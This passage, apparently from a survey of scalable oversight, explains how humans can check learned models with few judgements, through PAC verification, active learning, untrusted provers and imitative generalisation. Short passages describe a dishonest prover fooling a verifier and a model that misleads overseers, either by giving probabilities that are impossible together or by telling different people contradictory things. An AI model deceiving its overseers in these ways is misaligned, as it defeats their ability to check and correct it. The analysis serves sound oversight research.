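| It compares a weighted sum of the features with a cutoff | 524,288 |
| Nothing | 1,048,576 |

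If the list is known to have three entries, one study with only the three claimed features is enough to check it. If the rule may also forbid features, Goldman and Kearns add one study with all 20 features to show that none of the other 17 makes a study flawed.

The assumption that extra features never hurt allows many rules that aren't lists, such as "sound if it has a control group or at least 500 participants". *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (2026) proves that the smallest sound patterns and the largest flawed patterns together specify any rule of this kind. For the claimed rule, these are the same four studies as before, so the researcher can make the weaker assumption without judging any more studies. This wouldn't work if she tested with studies that had two of the three features and no others. Those are enough to identify a list, but they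 can't exclude a rule that also accepts studies with random allocation, a control group and a large sample.

Weighted sums require many more judgements because the weights may be negative. A sum with large weights on the three features and small ones on the other 17 can match the model's rule on every pattern except one. That exception can be any pattern with all three features or exactly two of them, so the expert has to judge all 4 × 2^17 such patterns.

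The number of judgements also depends on the rule. If the model's rule is that a study is sound when it has at least 11 of the 20 features, the expert has to judge every pattern with exactly 10 or 11 features, again assuming that extra features never make a sound study unsound. That takes 352,716 judgements instead of four.

The four answers can all match the model's predictions even if the researcher's assumption is false. For example, if experts reject any study with industry funding, and this is one of the other 17 features, the model is wrong on every industry-funded study that has the three features, but the four answers may not reveal it. The researcher can guard against this by adding a random audit of 299 studies, which brings the total to 303 judgements. If the model makes no errors in either check, it is right everywhere provided her assumption holds, and she has 95 per cent confidence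 that its error rate is below 1 per cent even if the assumption is false.

She may also have trouble finding the studies she needs to ask about. Her 10,000 studies can include at most 1 per cent of the possible patterns, and a study that does everything well but has no control group may not exist. Angluin illustrates this problem with X-rays of possible tumours, where a learning system may be unable to produce a realistic image with the features needed for a question. The researcher could describe an invented study, but the expert might judge a description differently from a real paper.

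### One possible exception

Choosing the questions doesn't always help. Suppose the researcher knows that the model's marks on the 10,000 studies contain at most one error, which could be in any of them. The class then has 10,001 rules: the model's own, and one for each mark that might be wrong. Goldman and Kearns use a class of this form to show how large the teaching dimension can get.

Each judgement rules out only one rival, so proving that there is no error takes 10,000 judgements. No class of that size needs more, since one judgement per rival is always enough. Accepting a 5 per cent risk of missing the error reduces the number only to 9,500, the same as for random sampling.

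The difficulty arises only if the researcher wants to show that the model is right on every case. If a claim about most cases is enough, she needs no human judgements, because she already knows that the model makes at most one error.

Once somebody has located an error, confirming it takes one judgement. If a colleague claims that the mark for study 4,127 is wrong and the expert agrees, that judgement settles all 10,000 marks, because there can be no second error. An equivalence query would also settle them at once, but only because the oracle would search for the error itself.

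### Finding a good rule without knowing that it is good

In active learning, an algorithm chooses which cases from a large unlabelled pool a person should label. Researchers had traditionally counted the labels needed both to find a good rule and to prove that its error rate is below ε. In *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan (2010) counted these labels separately and showed that finding a good rule can take far fewer labels than verifying it.

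Their main illustration uses intervals. To put it in terms of the caffeine studies, suppose a study is sound exactly when its dose falls within some range, which may be empty. Rank the doses on a scale from 0 to 1 so that stretches of equal length contain equal shares of the studies. Balcan and colleagues find the range in two phases:

1. The expert judges randomly chosen studies until she calls one sound.
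2. Two binary searches, one on each side of that study's dose, locate the ends of the range. The algorithm outputs the smallest range that contains every dose she accepted.

If the true range covers a tenth of the studies, the first phase takes ten judgements on average. Locating both ends to within 0.05 per cent takes at most eleven more per end, so about 32 judgements in total give an error rate below 0.1 per cent. Another 20 judgements would make the error rate a thousand times smaller.

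Now suppose the range is empty, so every study is flawed. The algorithm proposes the empty range until a study is judged sound, so its rule is correct before any judgements are made. If we divide the scale into 1,000 stretches of 0.1 per cent each, any one of them could be the true range. Each judgement tests only one stretch, so verifying the rule with 95 per cent confidence takes at least 950 judgements. In general, verification takes a number of judgements proportional to 1/ε, as a random audit does. This is the one-exception problem with stretches in place of single studies.

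Verifying took fewer judgements than learning for the 20 features but takes more for intervals, because "learning" means something different in each case. The researcher who learned the list of features in 20 judgements was certain of it when she finished, so her questions had also verified it. The algorithm for intervals only has to produce a good rule, and may have no way to confirm that the rule is good.

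The result extends well beyond intervals. Balcan and colleagues prove that active learning eventually needs fewer labels than learning from random examples for every class of finite VC dimension, a measure of how rich a class is. For many natural classes, including decision trees and linear separators on uniformly distributed data, the number of labels needed to find a good rule grows only with a power of log(1/ε). They also construct distributions for which this slow growth is impossible, though they call these contrived.

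The theorems assume that the class contains the correct rule and that the labels are free of errors. The savings also depend on facts that the learner doesn't know in advance. A range that covers a fraction w of the studies takes about 1/w judgements to find, so finding a very narrow one takes nearly as many as verification would. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between finding and verifying disappears if the bound has to hold uniformly over all possible rules and distributions. Their method also relied heavily on the distribution of cases, and *Activized Learning* (2011) took up this problem along with the size of the savings and the computing time.

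A model may therefore be good after modest human feedback, but its developers can't infer from this that confirming it will be cheap.

### Whether language models try to refute their own rules

When the researcher can't compute a specifying set, she might ask the model which studies the expert should judge. The model would then have to propose cases that could show its own rule to be wrong. A positive test is a case that the rule accepts, and a negative test is one that it rejects. Only negative tests can reveal that a rule is too strict, because every study such a rule accepts is sound, and only positive tests can reveal that a rule is too lenient. The four questions for the three-feature claim include one positive test and three negative ones, so they reveal both kinds of mistake.

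*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) measured which tests language models choose. It adapted an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to discover the hidden rule by proposing other triples. The rule is "any increasing sequence", but many people suspect "even numbers increasing by two" and try triples such as 8, 10, 12, which fit both rules.

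In the adapted game, a model sees three items, such as a bat, a seabird and a tarsier, and has to find the hidden category they belong to. The items all come from a narrow category, such as "vertebrate", but the hidden category is broader, such as "animal". In each turn the model either guesses the category or proposes three new items, along with its current hypothesis, and learns whether all three fit. A model that suspects "vertebrate" will learn nothing from three more vertebrates, but three insects would show that its hypothesis is too narrow. Twelve models each played 100 games of up to 20 turns.

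GPT-5.2-Chat did best and found the category in 75 per cent of games, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68 per cent. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best non-reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 41 per cent. The smallest models did poorly even with reasoning, and GPT-5-Nano succeeded in only 12 per cent of games.

Models that used more negative tests generally won more often. Positive tests made up 27 per cent of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66 to 82 per cent for the models without reasoning training. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between the share of positive tests and the success rate was −0.78. Individual models also used a smaller share of positive tests in games they won. For GPT-5.2-Chat, the share was about 20 per cent in games it won and 50 per cent in games it lost.

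This is a correlation, and a model may fall back on positive tests because it is already failing. In their failed games, the stronger models also tended to pursue irrelevant hypotheses about spelling or the number of vowels. Bertolazzi and colleagues designed the games so that the first hypothesis would usually be too narrow, which favours negative tests, so the results don't show how models would handle a rule that is too lenient. A second copy of each model answered its questions and classified its tests as positive or negative. For most models, the answers agreed with a human annotator's 85 to 95 per cent of the time, and a regression found no clear effect of wrong answers on success.

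Newer models may well choose better tests, but even GPT-5.2-Chat failed in a quarter of the games. A researcher who lets a model pick the expert's questions should therefore at least check that some of them are about studies the model marks as flawed.

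## Verifying a learned model with help from an untrusted prover

The caffeine researcher can use a random audit to measure how often a model is wrong, but not to tell whether a better model was possible. Suppose she buys a model from a company, and her expert disagrees with 16 per cent of its marks. The company replies that expert opinion on these studies is hard to predict and that no rule of the same kind would do much better. The company may be right, or it may have done careless work. To find out on her own, she would have to search for a better rule, which would take as many human judgements as training a model herself. The company has already done that work and could show her evidence, but she doesn't trust the company, so she needs evidence she can check with few judgements of her own.

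### Completeness and soundness

Goldwasser and colleagues call this task PAC verification. The company is the prover and the researcher is the verifier. In the basic version, both draw random labelled examples, each consisting of a case and the correct answer to it, so every example the researcher draws takes one human judgement. The two parties exchange messages, and at the end the verifier either outputs a rule h or rejects. L(h) is again the error rate of h, and L(H) the lowest error rate in the class H. The protocol has to meet two conditions for every distribution of cases:

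- **Completeness:** if the prover follows the protocol, the verifier outputs a rule with L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε with probability at least 1 − δ.
- **Soundness:** whatever the prover does, the verifier outputs a rule with L(h) > L(H) + ε with probability at most δ.

A verifier who rejected everything would satisfy soundness but not completeness. Soundness must hold even against a prover with unlimited computing power, while an honest prover must be able to do its part efficiently.

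The verifier compares the model with the best rule in the class because a perfect rule may not exist. If experts are split on borderline studies, every rule will disagree with some of their verdicts, and a verifier who required an error rate below 1 per cent would have to reject even the best rule.

Verification is easy when the researcher knows that the class contains a perfect rule, because L(H) is then zero and she only has to estimate L(h). This takes on the order of 1/ε² judgements for any class. Learning such a rule takes at least on the order of d/ε judgements, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules in the class can mark in every possible way. The saving can be arbitrarily large because d can be. But the prover contributes only the rule, which the researcher checks with an ordinary audit.

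Without that knowledge, L(h) is as easy to estimate as before. The hard part is showing that L(H) is not much lower, which is a claim about every rule in the class.

### A certificate for one cutoff

Goldwasser and colleagues solve this for cutoff rules with what they call a certificate of loss, a short piece of evidence that every rule in the class makes at least a certain share of errors. Take the toy class "a study is flawed if it has fewer than k participants", with invented numbers:

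1. The company proposes k = 50.
2. It claims that 8 per cent of all studies have fewer than 50 participants but are sound, and that another 8 per cent have 50 or more but are flawed. Its rule gets both groups wrong, which accounts for the 16 per cent.
3. The researcher draws random studies, has the expert judge them, and checks that each group is about as large as the company claims.
4. If so, she accepts the rule.

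A higher cutoff would still mark the whole first group flawed, and a lower one would still mark the whole second group sound. Every cutoff is therefore wrong on at least 8 per cent of studies, and the company's error rate is at most twice the best possible.

An honest company can always find such a cutoff, at least approximately. As k rises from zero, the share of small, sound studies grows from zero, while the share of large, flawed ones shrinks to zero. The two shares are equal at some k, and the company can propose that k as the cutoff. The drawback is the factor of two, which leaves the researcher unable to tell whether the best cutoff misclassifies 8 per cent of studies or 16 per cent.

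Measuring both shares to within two percentage points at 95 per cent confidence takes about 5,500 judgements by Hoeffding's inequality, or about 920 by the normal approximation. She could find a good cutoff herself with a similar number of judgements, so the company's help saves her few judgements when there is only one cutoff.

### Many cutoffs at once

The researcher can use fewer judgements when the rule has many parts. Suppose the literature covers d topics and each has its own cutoff. The company sends d cutoffs and the sizes of 2d groups, two for each topic. Measuring every group separately would take a number of judgements proportional to d, but the researcher only needs to know whether the list as a whole is accurate.

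Statisticians call this identity testing, which means deciding whether random draws came from a fully described distribution. One way to do it is to count the pairs of draws that fall into the same group. Suppose the company claims that its errors are spread evenly over 10,000 groups, when in fact they are spread evenly over only 5,000 of them. Among 500 randomly drawn errors there are 124,750 pairs. If the claim were true, about 12 pairs would fall into the same group, but here about 25 do. So 500 errors, which take about 3,100 judgements to collect at an error rate of 16 per cent, are usually enough to expose the false claim, even though most groups never appear in the sample. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of draws, the number of draws needed grows only with the square root of the number of groups.

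A company with a poor rule can't avoid this test. If its cutoff for some topic is far too high, the rule wrongly rejects many small studies but wrongly accepts only a few large ones. To make these errors look unavoidable, the company has to claim that there are more large, flawed studies than there really are.

For fixed ε and δ, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this verifier needs on the order of √d random examples, up to logarithmic factors, while learning the class takes at least on the order of d. The prover sends a single message, and the verifier never chooses a question. They also show that, without a prover, it still takes about d examples to learn a rule whose error rate is within a factor of two of the best, or to estimate the best rule's error rate, so neither of these easier goals explains the saving.

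### What the square root costs

Mutreja and Shafer (2026), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, remove the factor of two and treat a broader class, in which a study is sound if its dose falls into any of d ranges. Their verifier also draws only random examples:

1. The prover divides the scale of doses into d/ε stretches that contain equal shares of the studies. For each stretch, it reports how many of the studies are sound.
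2. The verifier runs an identity test on this description.
3. If the description passes, the verifier computes the best set of ranges from it, which takes no further judgements.

Using stretches instead of exact doses adds little error, because d ranges have only 2d ends and each stretch contains only a fraction ε/d of the studies.

The number of examples needed depends on the number of stretches, n = d/ε. An identity test on n stretches takes on the order of √n/ε² = √d/ε^2.5 examples, multiplied by log(1/δ) for confidence. The honest prover needs far more, because its description must be accurate to within about ε/√n to be sure of passing. Learning a distribution that precisely takes on the order of n²/ε² = d²/ε⁴ examples.

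The table shows how these numbers grow for ε = 10 per cent and δ = 5 per cent. The theorems leave constant factors unspecified, and the table sets them all to one, so it is useful mainly for comparing rows.

| Ranges d | Learning alone | Verifier | Honest prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,300 | 9,500 | 100 million |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 95,000 | 1 trillion |
| 1,000,000 | 100 million | 950,000 | 10,000 trillion |

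The prover's help saves the verifier almost no human judgements at d = 100, but reduces the number needed by a factor of about a hundred at d = 1,000,000. If the prover's examples also come from people, the two parties together use far more human judgements than the verifier would have used alone. The arrangement makes sense only if the prover already has the data or can get it much more easily.

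Mutreja and Shafer also prove that no protocol can do much better than the square root. For every class of VC dimension d, a verifier who draws random examples needs at least (C√d − c)/ε² of them, for some constants C and c, even at a failure probability of one third. This holds even if the prover knows the whole distribution. The reason is again coincidences. Take d equally common cases that the rules in the class can mark in every possible way, and compare two situations:

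- The expert's verdict on each case is a fair coin flip, made afresh each time. Every rule is then wrong half the time.
- The expert leans slightly one way on each case and gives her preferred verdict with probability 1/2 + ε. One rule in the class then errs only 1/2 − ε of the time.

In the second situation, a dishonest prover can claim to be in the first and give the verifier a useless rule. The verifier can detect this only by comparing verdicts on a case that appears more than once. Two verdicts on the same case agree with probability 1/2 in the first situation and 1/2 + 2ε² in the second, and telling these apart takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ pairs. A sample of m examples contains about m²/(2d) such pairs, so m has to be on the order of √d/ε².

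Developers rarely know how their model compares with the best in any class. Mutreja and Shafer therefore also define a version in which the rule only has to be nearly as good as what a specified algorithm would produce on average. This version works for algorithms that use the data only through averages, such as the share of sound studies among those with a control group. The verifier runs the algorithm, the prover supplies the averages, and the verifier tests them against random examples. If each batch of averages divides the cases into s groups, the number of examples needed grows with √s.

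### When the prover's help saves nothing

Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a class for which verifying takes as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. There are about d² possible cases, and every rule in the class marks exactly half of them sound. If all the cases are in fact sound, every rule is wrong on half of them, and the best rule is the one whose errors fall on cases that rarely occur.

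To check the company's rule, the researcher has to know which cases are rare. The company can send her a list of frequencies, but testing a list of d² frequencies takes about √(d²) = d draws. For the topics with separate cutoffs, the list had about d entries and the test took about √d draws. The prover helps with separate cutoffs but not here, because the list the verifier must test here is longer relative to the number of examples needed for learning.

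This result applies only to proper verification, in which the verifier must output a rule from the class. Without that requirement, she could mark every study sound. The result also counts draws rather than human judgements. The expert's verdicts contain no information about which cases are rare, and a researcher with many unjudged studies could count how often each case occurs without consulting anyone. The example therefore doesn't show that she needs d human judgements.

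### Letting the prover answer the questions

When unjudged cases are easy to collect, the researcher can ask the prover to judge them. Goldwasser and colleagues call this query delegation. In its simplest form, she sends the company a million studies to label, then runs the zero-failure test on the labels, using 299 human judgements on a secret random sample. If the labels pass, she can train a model on all of them. The number of human judgements depends on the share of false labels she can tolerate, not on d.

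*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* shows that a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class, for fixed ε and δ, if the honest prover may use unlimited computing power. This does not contradict the square-root bound of Mutreja and Shafer, because it assumes that each case has one fixed answer, which the prover can look up. In the hard case behind the square-root bound, each verdict is random, so no prover can predict it. The number of judgements the researcher needs therefore depends on whether experts would give the same verdict twice. If a company can supply nearly perfect labels for any study, it already has what she wanted to buy, and she is back to auditing it at random.

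Other protocols use delegated questions to find structure in the correct rule. In one by Goldwasser and colleagues, the prover may ask about any case, while the verifier only draws random examples. Each study has n yes/no features, all patterns of features are equally common, and each pattern has a fixed answer. The verifier wants to find every set of features whose parity (whether the study has an odd or even number of them) is noticeably correlated with the answer. If only a few parities matter, she can reconstruct the rule from their correlations.

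Measuring one correlation takes few random examples, but there are 2^n sets of features. The prover's answers let the verifier run an algorithm that finds the important sets. To catch lies, she starts with studies whose answers she knows, flips the same secretly chosen feature in each, and combines the results into a larger set of studies. The prover has to answer for every study that differs from a member of this larger set in exactly one feature. The studies she started with are among these, but the prover can't tell which ones.

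The protocol saves computing time but not human judgements. For 100 features, a minimum correlation of 0.1 and δ = 5 per cent, it uses more than 300,000 labelled examples. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, about 58,000 examples would be enough to measure all 2^100 correlations at once, but no computer could calculate that many.

*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* provides two general tools for building such protocols. The first builds a verification protocol from an algorithm that estimates how far the correct answers are from the nearest rule in a class, since that distance is the L(H) the verifier lacks. The second lets a verifier who chooses her questions draw only random examples herself and have the prover answer the chosen questions. Whether this works depends on the pattern of the questions. With these tools, the number of examples needed to find the strongest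 parities no longer depends on n.

For rules that depend on only k of the n features, the verifier needs on the order of 2^k random examples when all patterns are equally common. With three relevant features, this is some constant times eight, whether there are 20 features or 20,000. Here too the prover mostly saves computation. For three relevant features out of 20, the VC dimension is at most 18, so learning without a prover also takes few examples. For a much richer class, circuits of fixed depth with parity gates, the verifier needs a quasi-polynomial number of random examples. One quasi-polynomial function, n^(log₂ n), is already about 19 trillion for 100 features.

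### The link with identity testing

Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) explain in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* why several of these protocols use identity testing. An ordinary identity test has to detect any difference between the prover's description and the real distribution, which is often infeasible. With 40 yes/no features, checking that all patterns are equally common takes on the order of 2^20 draws, about a million. But a verifier needs to detect only differences that would change the error rate of some rule in the class. If every rule has nearly the same error rate under the description as in reality, the best rule for the description is also nearly the best in reality.

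Bun and colleagues define a test that detects only differences that a given family of yes/no functions can distinguish. For a family of VC dimension d, the test needs at most on the order of d/ε² draws. They show that such tests yield verification protocols in which the verifier draws random examples. One such protocol is for rules that accept a study if its features fall into any of k separate boxes, such as a range of doses combined with a range of sample sizes.

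The converse is weaker, and they call the equivalence "mild". A verification protocol yields an identity test only for a restricted set of distributions, and only if the protocol is testable, which means it is designed for one distribution of cases and may reject if the real one differs. From this they derive a lower bound for testable protocols based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the rules in a class can fit random labels. For identity tests, there is a quadratic gap between their upper and lower bounds, so the exact number of examples needed is still unknown.

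### From labelled examples to human judgements

Counting each of the verifier's labelled examples as one human judgement requires several assumptions about the expert, but the basic protocols don't require her to be right or even consistent, because they allow the answer to a case to be random. The guarantee therefore concerns her verdicts, not the truth. If she wrongly rejects every industry-funded study, the best rule in the class does the same, and a prover who offers it will pass.

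As in an ordinary audit, the researcher also has to draw her examples independently and keep them secret until the prover has committed itself.

The most demanding assumption is that the prover's labels come from the same kind of judge as the verifier's. The identity tests guarantee acceptance only if the description is nearly exact. With 10,000 stretches and ε = 10 per cent, it has to be accurate to within about 0.1 per cent. If the company's experts are stricter than the researcher's and reject an extra 1 per cent of studies, an honest company is no longer guaranteed to pass. The same applies if the company replaces its experts with a model trained to predict their verdicts.

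## Imitative generalisation, in which humans judge the rules a model proposes

In the checks so far, an expert could judge any study by reading it, but some questions can't be answered that way. Suppose the caffeine researcher wants to know which findings will hold up when another laboratory repeats the study. Other laboratories have already repeated 10,000 older studies, so she knows how those turned out, but nobody has repeated the 10,000 most recent ones. An expert who reads a recent study can only guess whether its findings will hold up, so her judgements can't be used to audit a model's predictions. A model trained on the older studies may predict their outcomes well and still fail on the recent ones, which use different methods.

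Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original debate proposal, suggested that people should do the generalising instead of the model. He called the scheme "learning the prior", and Beth Barnes's simplified version is called imitative generalisation. A model searches for a text, z, that sets out what can be learned from the old data. People judge how plausible z is and use it to try to predict the old outcomes. They then use the text that does best on both counts to make predictions on new cases, and another model learns to imitate those predictions.

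The scheme is meant for data too extensive for anyone to read. With z, a person never has to consider more than one old case at a time. If the old data fitted on a few pages, z would be unnecessary, because a person could read everything, draw her own conclusions and make predictions for a random sample of the new cases, and a model could imitate her on the rest.

### Huskies on snow

Barnes's example is about dog breeds. The labellers know what a dog is but can't tell the breeds apart, and they have no guidebook. They do have a large collection of labelled photos in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. In the new, unlabelled photos, some of the huskies are on grass. A network trained on the old photos might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog resembling a wolf, or that a photo shows a husky if its lower half is mostly white. Both rules fit the old photos perfectly. The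 scheme chooses between them as follows:

1. A model proposes texts that explain how to recognise each breed.
2. A person rates how plausible each text is. She finds the wolf text much more plausible than the snow text, even if she has never seen a husky.
3. With a text in hand, she looks at old photos one at a time and gives a probability for each breed.
4. The model keeps the text with the best combined score.
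5. People use the winning text to label a random sample of the new photos, including some taken on grass.
6. Another model learns to imitate these labels and applies them to the remaining new photos.

The imitator in the last step learns from the same collection of photos that it then labels. No network has to generalise a rule from snow to grass, because the people with the text have already done so.

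The combined score is the log prior plus the log likelihood:

score(z) = log Prior(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z),

where the sum runs over the old cases, xᵢ is a case, yᵢ is its known answer, and P is the probability a person gives to that answer when she takes z as true. By Bayes' rule, the text with the highest score is the one she would consider most probable if she could take all the old data into account. The text may itself express uncertainty, for example by giving a range for some quantity.

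Suppose, with invented numbers, that either text leads her to give the correct label a probability of 0.95 on every photo. If she considers the wolf text a million times as plausible, it wins by ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. But if the snow text raised the probability to 0.96, it would gain ln(0.96/0.95), about 0.0105, on each photo and overtake the wolf text after 1,320 photos. Differences in likelihood add up over the photos but the prior is counted only once, so her sense of plausibility only decides between texts that fit about equally well. The best text would probably describe the dog and add that huskies in the old collection happen to be on snow. It would fit the old photos as well as the snow text does without misleading anyone about the new ones.

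People may find it easier to compare two texts than to give either a probability. The priors affect which text is chosen only through their ratio, so a comparison is enough if the person says how much more plausible one text is. Otherwise, a model has to infer this from many comparisons.

### The number of judgements at each stage

For the replication problem, suppose the search tries 1,000 texts, which is probably far too few. If people did all the work, the numbers would be:

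| Question to a person | Human judgements |
|---|---|
| How plausible is this text? | 1,000 |
| Given this text, how likely is it that this older study replicated? | 10,000,000 |
| Given the winning text, how likely is it that this recent study will replicate? | 10,000 |

The scheme therefore trains models to imitate people at all three stages. People answer a sample of the questions, and these models answer the rest. The number of human judgements needed for training depends on how easily a network learns to imitate people, which no theorem establishes.

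Checking the imitator on the recent studies is an ordinary random audit. If the researcher collects 299 fresh human predictions after z is fixed and finds no disagreements, they can be 95 per cent confident that the imitator departs from what a person with z would say on fewer than 1 per cent of the studies. The researcher has to define a disagreement, for example as a difference of more than ten percentage points. The audit doesn't show that the predictions are true. If z is misleading, the person and the imitator will both be wrong, and the outcomes that could reveal this don't exist yet.

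The imitator for the older studies is harder to check because its errors add up over 10,000 studies. If the prior favours one text by 13.8, an average bias of 0.0014 per study towards the other is enough to reverse the result. The researcher could compare the two texts without an imitator by having people make predictions with each text on a random sample of older studies. Suppose the difference between the two log probabilities has a standard deviation of 0.3 across studies. If one text is better by an average of 0.1 per study, a sample of about 35 studies will usually be enough to detect it. To detect an average difference of 0.0014, she would need about 9,500 of the 10,000.

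Searching for the best text also makes the imitators less reliable, because a search for high scores tends to find texts that the imitators overrate. In Barnes's version, people therefore keep judging the texts under consideration, and the developers retrain the imitators on these judgements. If ten successive versions of an imitator each had to pass a fresh audit, Angluin's schedule of increasingly long tests would require up to 6,813 judgements. At the end, a person can rate the winning text herself with one judgement if she can read it.

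### A text too long to read

A few pages can describe the common dog breeds, but a text containing everything an image model has learned would be enormous. A shorter text would leave people less accurate than a network trained directly on the data, so developers would have a reason to use the network instead. Even a good text might not make a reader as accurate as somebody who had practised on the old cases for years.

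Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger discuss this problem in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022). Irving treats the single long text as a thought experiment and replaces it with a generative model that produces statements on request, preferably with probabilities attached. He thinks z may well be the network's weights, with no separate text.

The length of z is less of a problem for predictions than for the prior. To label a photo of a large grey dog, a person needs only the passages on similar breeds, and two debating models could find these for her. But the prior depends on all of z, because if even one statement is certainly false, the probability that all of z is true is zero.

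Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Barnes suggests that z could be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as that a certain neuron responds to dogs' ears. With these notes, even a blind person could label photos by checking whether the parts for pointed ears, a tail and a fluffy coat were active. With text alone, she would have to work through the image pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether notes could explain a whole network well enough for a person to use everything the network has learned, or to judge whether it is plausible.

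Searching for a good text is also difficult, because a text can't be improved by small numerical adjustments the way a network's weights can. People could suggest texts or changes to the current one, and a model could learn to imitate their suggestions. This would add human work that the table above doesn't include.

### Probabilities that do not multiply

People are often bad at judging how probable even a simple statement is. The scheme can tolerate moderate errors in the prior they supply, since a large amount of data outweighs them. There may also be no better prior than theirs, because if people, with whatever help models can give them, came to trust the network's prior more, they could adopt it.

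Irving raises a different concern, that even if people can give a probability for each statement in z, it is unclear how to combine them into one for all of z. He takes four paraphrases of the statement that a husky is a large, fluffy dog similar to a wolf, adds the statement that tomatoes are usually red, and gives each a probability of 0.9. The four paraphrases are almost certainly all true or all false, so their joint probability is about 0.9. Including the statement about tomatoes lowers it to about 0.8. Multiplying all five probabilities would give 0.59, and with a thousand paraphrases multiplication would give about 10⁻⁴⁶ instead of 0.9.

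Sorting the statements into groups and multiplying only between groups doesn't solve the problem, because the groups have no clear boundaries. A neural network can usually produce a series of statements that leads from huskies to tomatoes, with each one closely related to the next.

Irving hopes that the probability of z could be computed from the joint probabilities of all sets of n statements, for some small n, though he doesn't know how. For 1,000 statements, there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, so imitators would have to estimate most of these joint probabilities as well. Pairs are not enough in general. For example, two statements about a roll of a fair four-sided die could be "it shows 1 or 2" and "it shows 1 or 3", and a third could be either "it shows 2 or 3" or "it shows 1 or 4". In both cases, each statement is true with probability 1/2, and both statements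 in any pair are true with probability 1/4. But the probability that all three are true is 0 if the third is "it shows 2 or 3" and 1/4 if it is "it shows 1 or 4".

Shah suggested settling the probability of z by debate. One model states a probability for z and for each half of it, its opponent disputes one of these numbers, and they keep halving until they disagree about a single sentence. If z has 1,024 sentences, this takes ten halvings and leaves a person to judge how probable that one sentence is given the rest of z. Irving replied that this seems to assume that the probability of z can be computed from pairs of statements, since the person only judges one or two at a time. Shah conceded that the person couldn't immediately answer the final question, but thought that the models could debate it too, quoting from the rest of z as needed. Irving answered that neither he nor Shah knew what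 such a debate would look like or whether a person could judge it, and took this as evidence that a workable protocol might not exist.

Shah also argued that if the probability of z depends only approximately on small sets of statements, a sufficiently capable model will eventually find a misleading argument that exploits the error in the approximation. Irving replied that a safety margin can cover an error with a known limit, however intelligent the model is. For example, no choice of inputs can push the rounding errors in a numerically stable calculation past their proven bound, but nobody has proved such a bound for z.

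A model could also give answers that look reasonable one at a time but are impossible together. Suppose z contains 1,000 mutually exclusive explanations for why studies fail to replicate, and the model gives each a probability of 5 per cent. A person who examines ten of them sees no contradiction, because they add up to only 50 per cent, but all 1,000 add up to 5,000 per cent. Irving calls this "lie via normalization". In this simplified case, random sampling exposes the problem, since an average of 5 per cent across 100 sampled explanations implies an impossible total for the full set. He thinks a working version of the scheme would need a global check of this kind, which cross-examination within one debate doesn't provide.

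Hubinger gives an example based on an argument by the economist Tyler Cowen, without vouching for the economics. Stimulus spending makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage only if it doesn't. A model could recommend stimulus to one person and a higher minimum wage to another, and neither person would notice the contradiction. He proposes letting debaters point out what an opponent would have answered to a different question.

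### Explanations and the rule in use

A simpler scheme would train a model to explain each prediction and penalise explanations that sound suspicious. Nothing in this training makes the explanation match how the model made its prediction, so a person who approves the explanation learns little about how the model will behave on recent studies. In imitative generalisation, z scores well only if people who rely on it predict the old outcomes correctly, and people use the same z to produce the new answers. The rule that people judged is therefore the rule in use, apart from any errors by the imitator.

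This is less secure if z is an annotated network. The search might attach the note "detects huskies" to a part of the network that detects snow, with no loss of accuracy on the old photos. The prior has to rule this out. A person who saw that snow alone could activate the supposed husky detector should rate the notes as very implausible. But she would have to understand how the parts of the network affect one another, which is much harder than judging a sentence about dogs.

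The imitator is a neural network whose reasoning nobody has inspected. Like any model that has passed a random audit, it could still give disastrous answers so rarely that the audit missed them.

### Experiments with written rules

A search found no experiment that runs the full scheme, in which people rate texts, predict past data and answer new cases. Some recent experiments resemble parts of it.

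For *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), three annotators with graduate-level scientific training each answered 100 synthetic reasoning questions, choosing from three hypotheses the one that best explained the observations and was most concise. Their 300 judgements agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An automatic quality measure matched the majority choice on 79 per cent of the questions, and a rule based on length matched it on 51 per cent. With 100 questions, the margin of error on the 79 per cent is about eight points. People can apparently agree on which short rule is better, but these annotators judged fit and simplicity together, and imitative generalisation needs a separate prior.

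*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini and colleagues, 2026) describes ExperiGen, a system in which one language model proposes rules in plain English and another tests them statistically on real data. One of its tasks was to predict which replies on the Reddit forum Change My View would persuade the original poster. Five professors provided 25 assessments of the proposed rules, each with four ratings, for a total of 100 human judgements. They considered 88 per cent of the rules novel and 76 per cent worth pursuing, though the abstract gives the second figure as 70 per cent.

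These ratings are not priors either, because the professors saw the experimental designs along with the rules and also rewarded novelty. One reviewer praised a rule that the existing literature would not have led them to expect, and such a rule would probably get a low prior.

A language model or a logistic regression, not a person, used the rules to make predictions, and Sengupta and colleagues reported whichever did better. On Change My View, GPT-4o was 77.5 per cent accurate with the rules and 69 per cent accurate with a few solved examples instead. In detecting mental stress in texts from a different source, the solved examples did slightly better, at 81.6 per cent against 80.8 per cent for the rules.

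One ExperiGen result closely resembles the husky problem. In speeches from the US Congress, an earlier method found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was a sign of a Republican speaker. But the majority party uses the phrase more, and 95 per cent of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. When ExperiGen took the session into account, the phrase lost its predictive power, and in sessions with a Democratic majority the relationship reversed. A statistical test could reveal this because the other 5 per cent of the speeches came from sessions with a Democratic majority. In Barnes's photos, every husky is on snow, so only a person judging the snow rule's plausibility could reject it, as no test on the old data could.

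## Debate with cross-examination, in which one disputed step goes to the human

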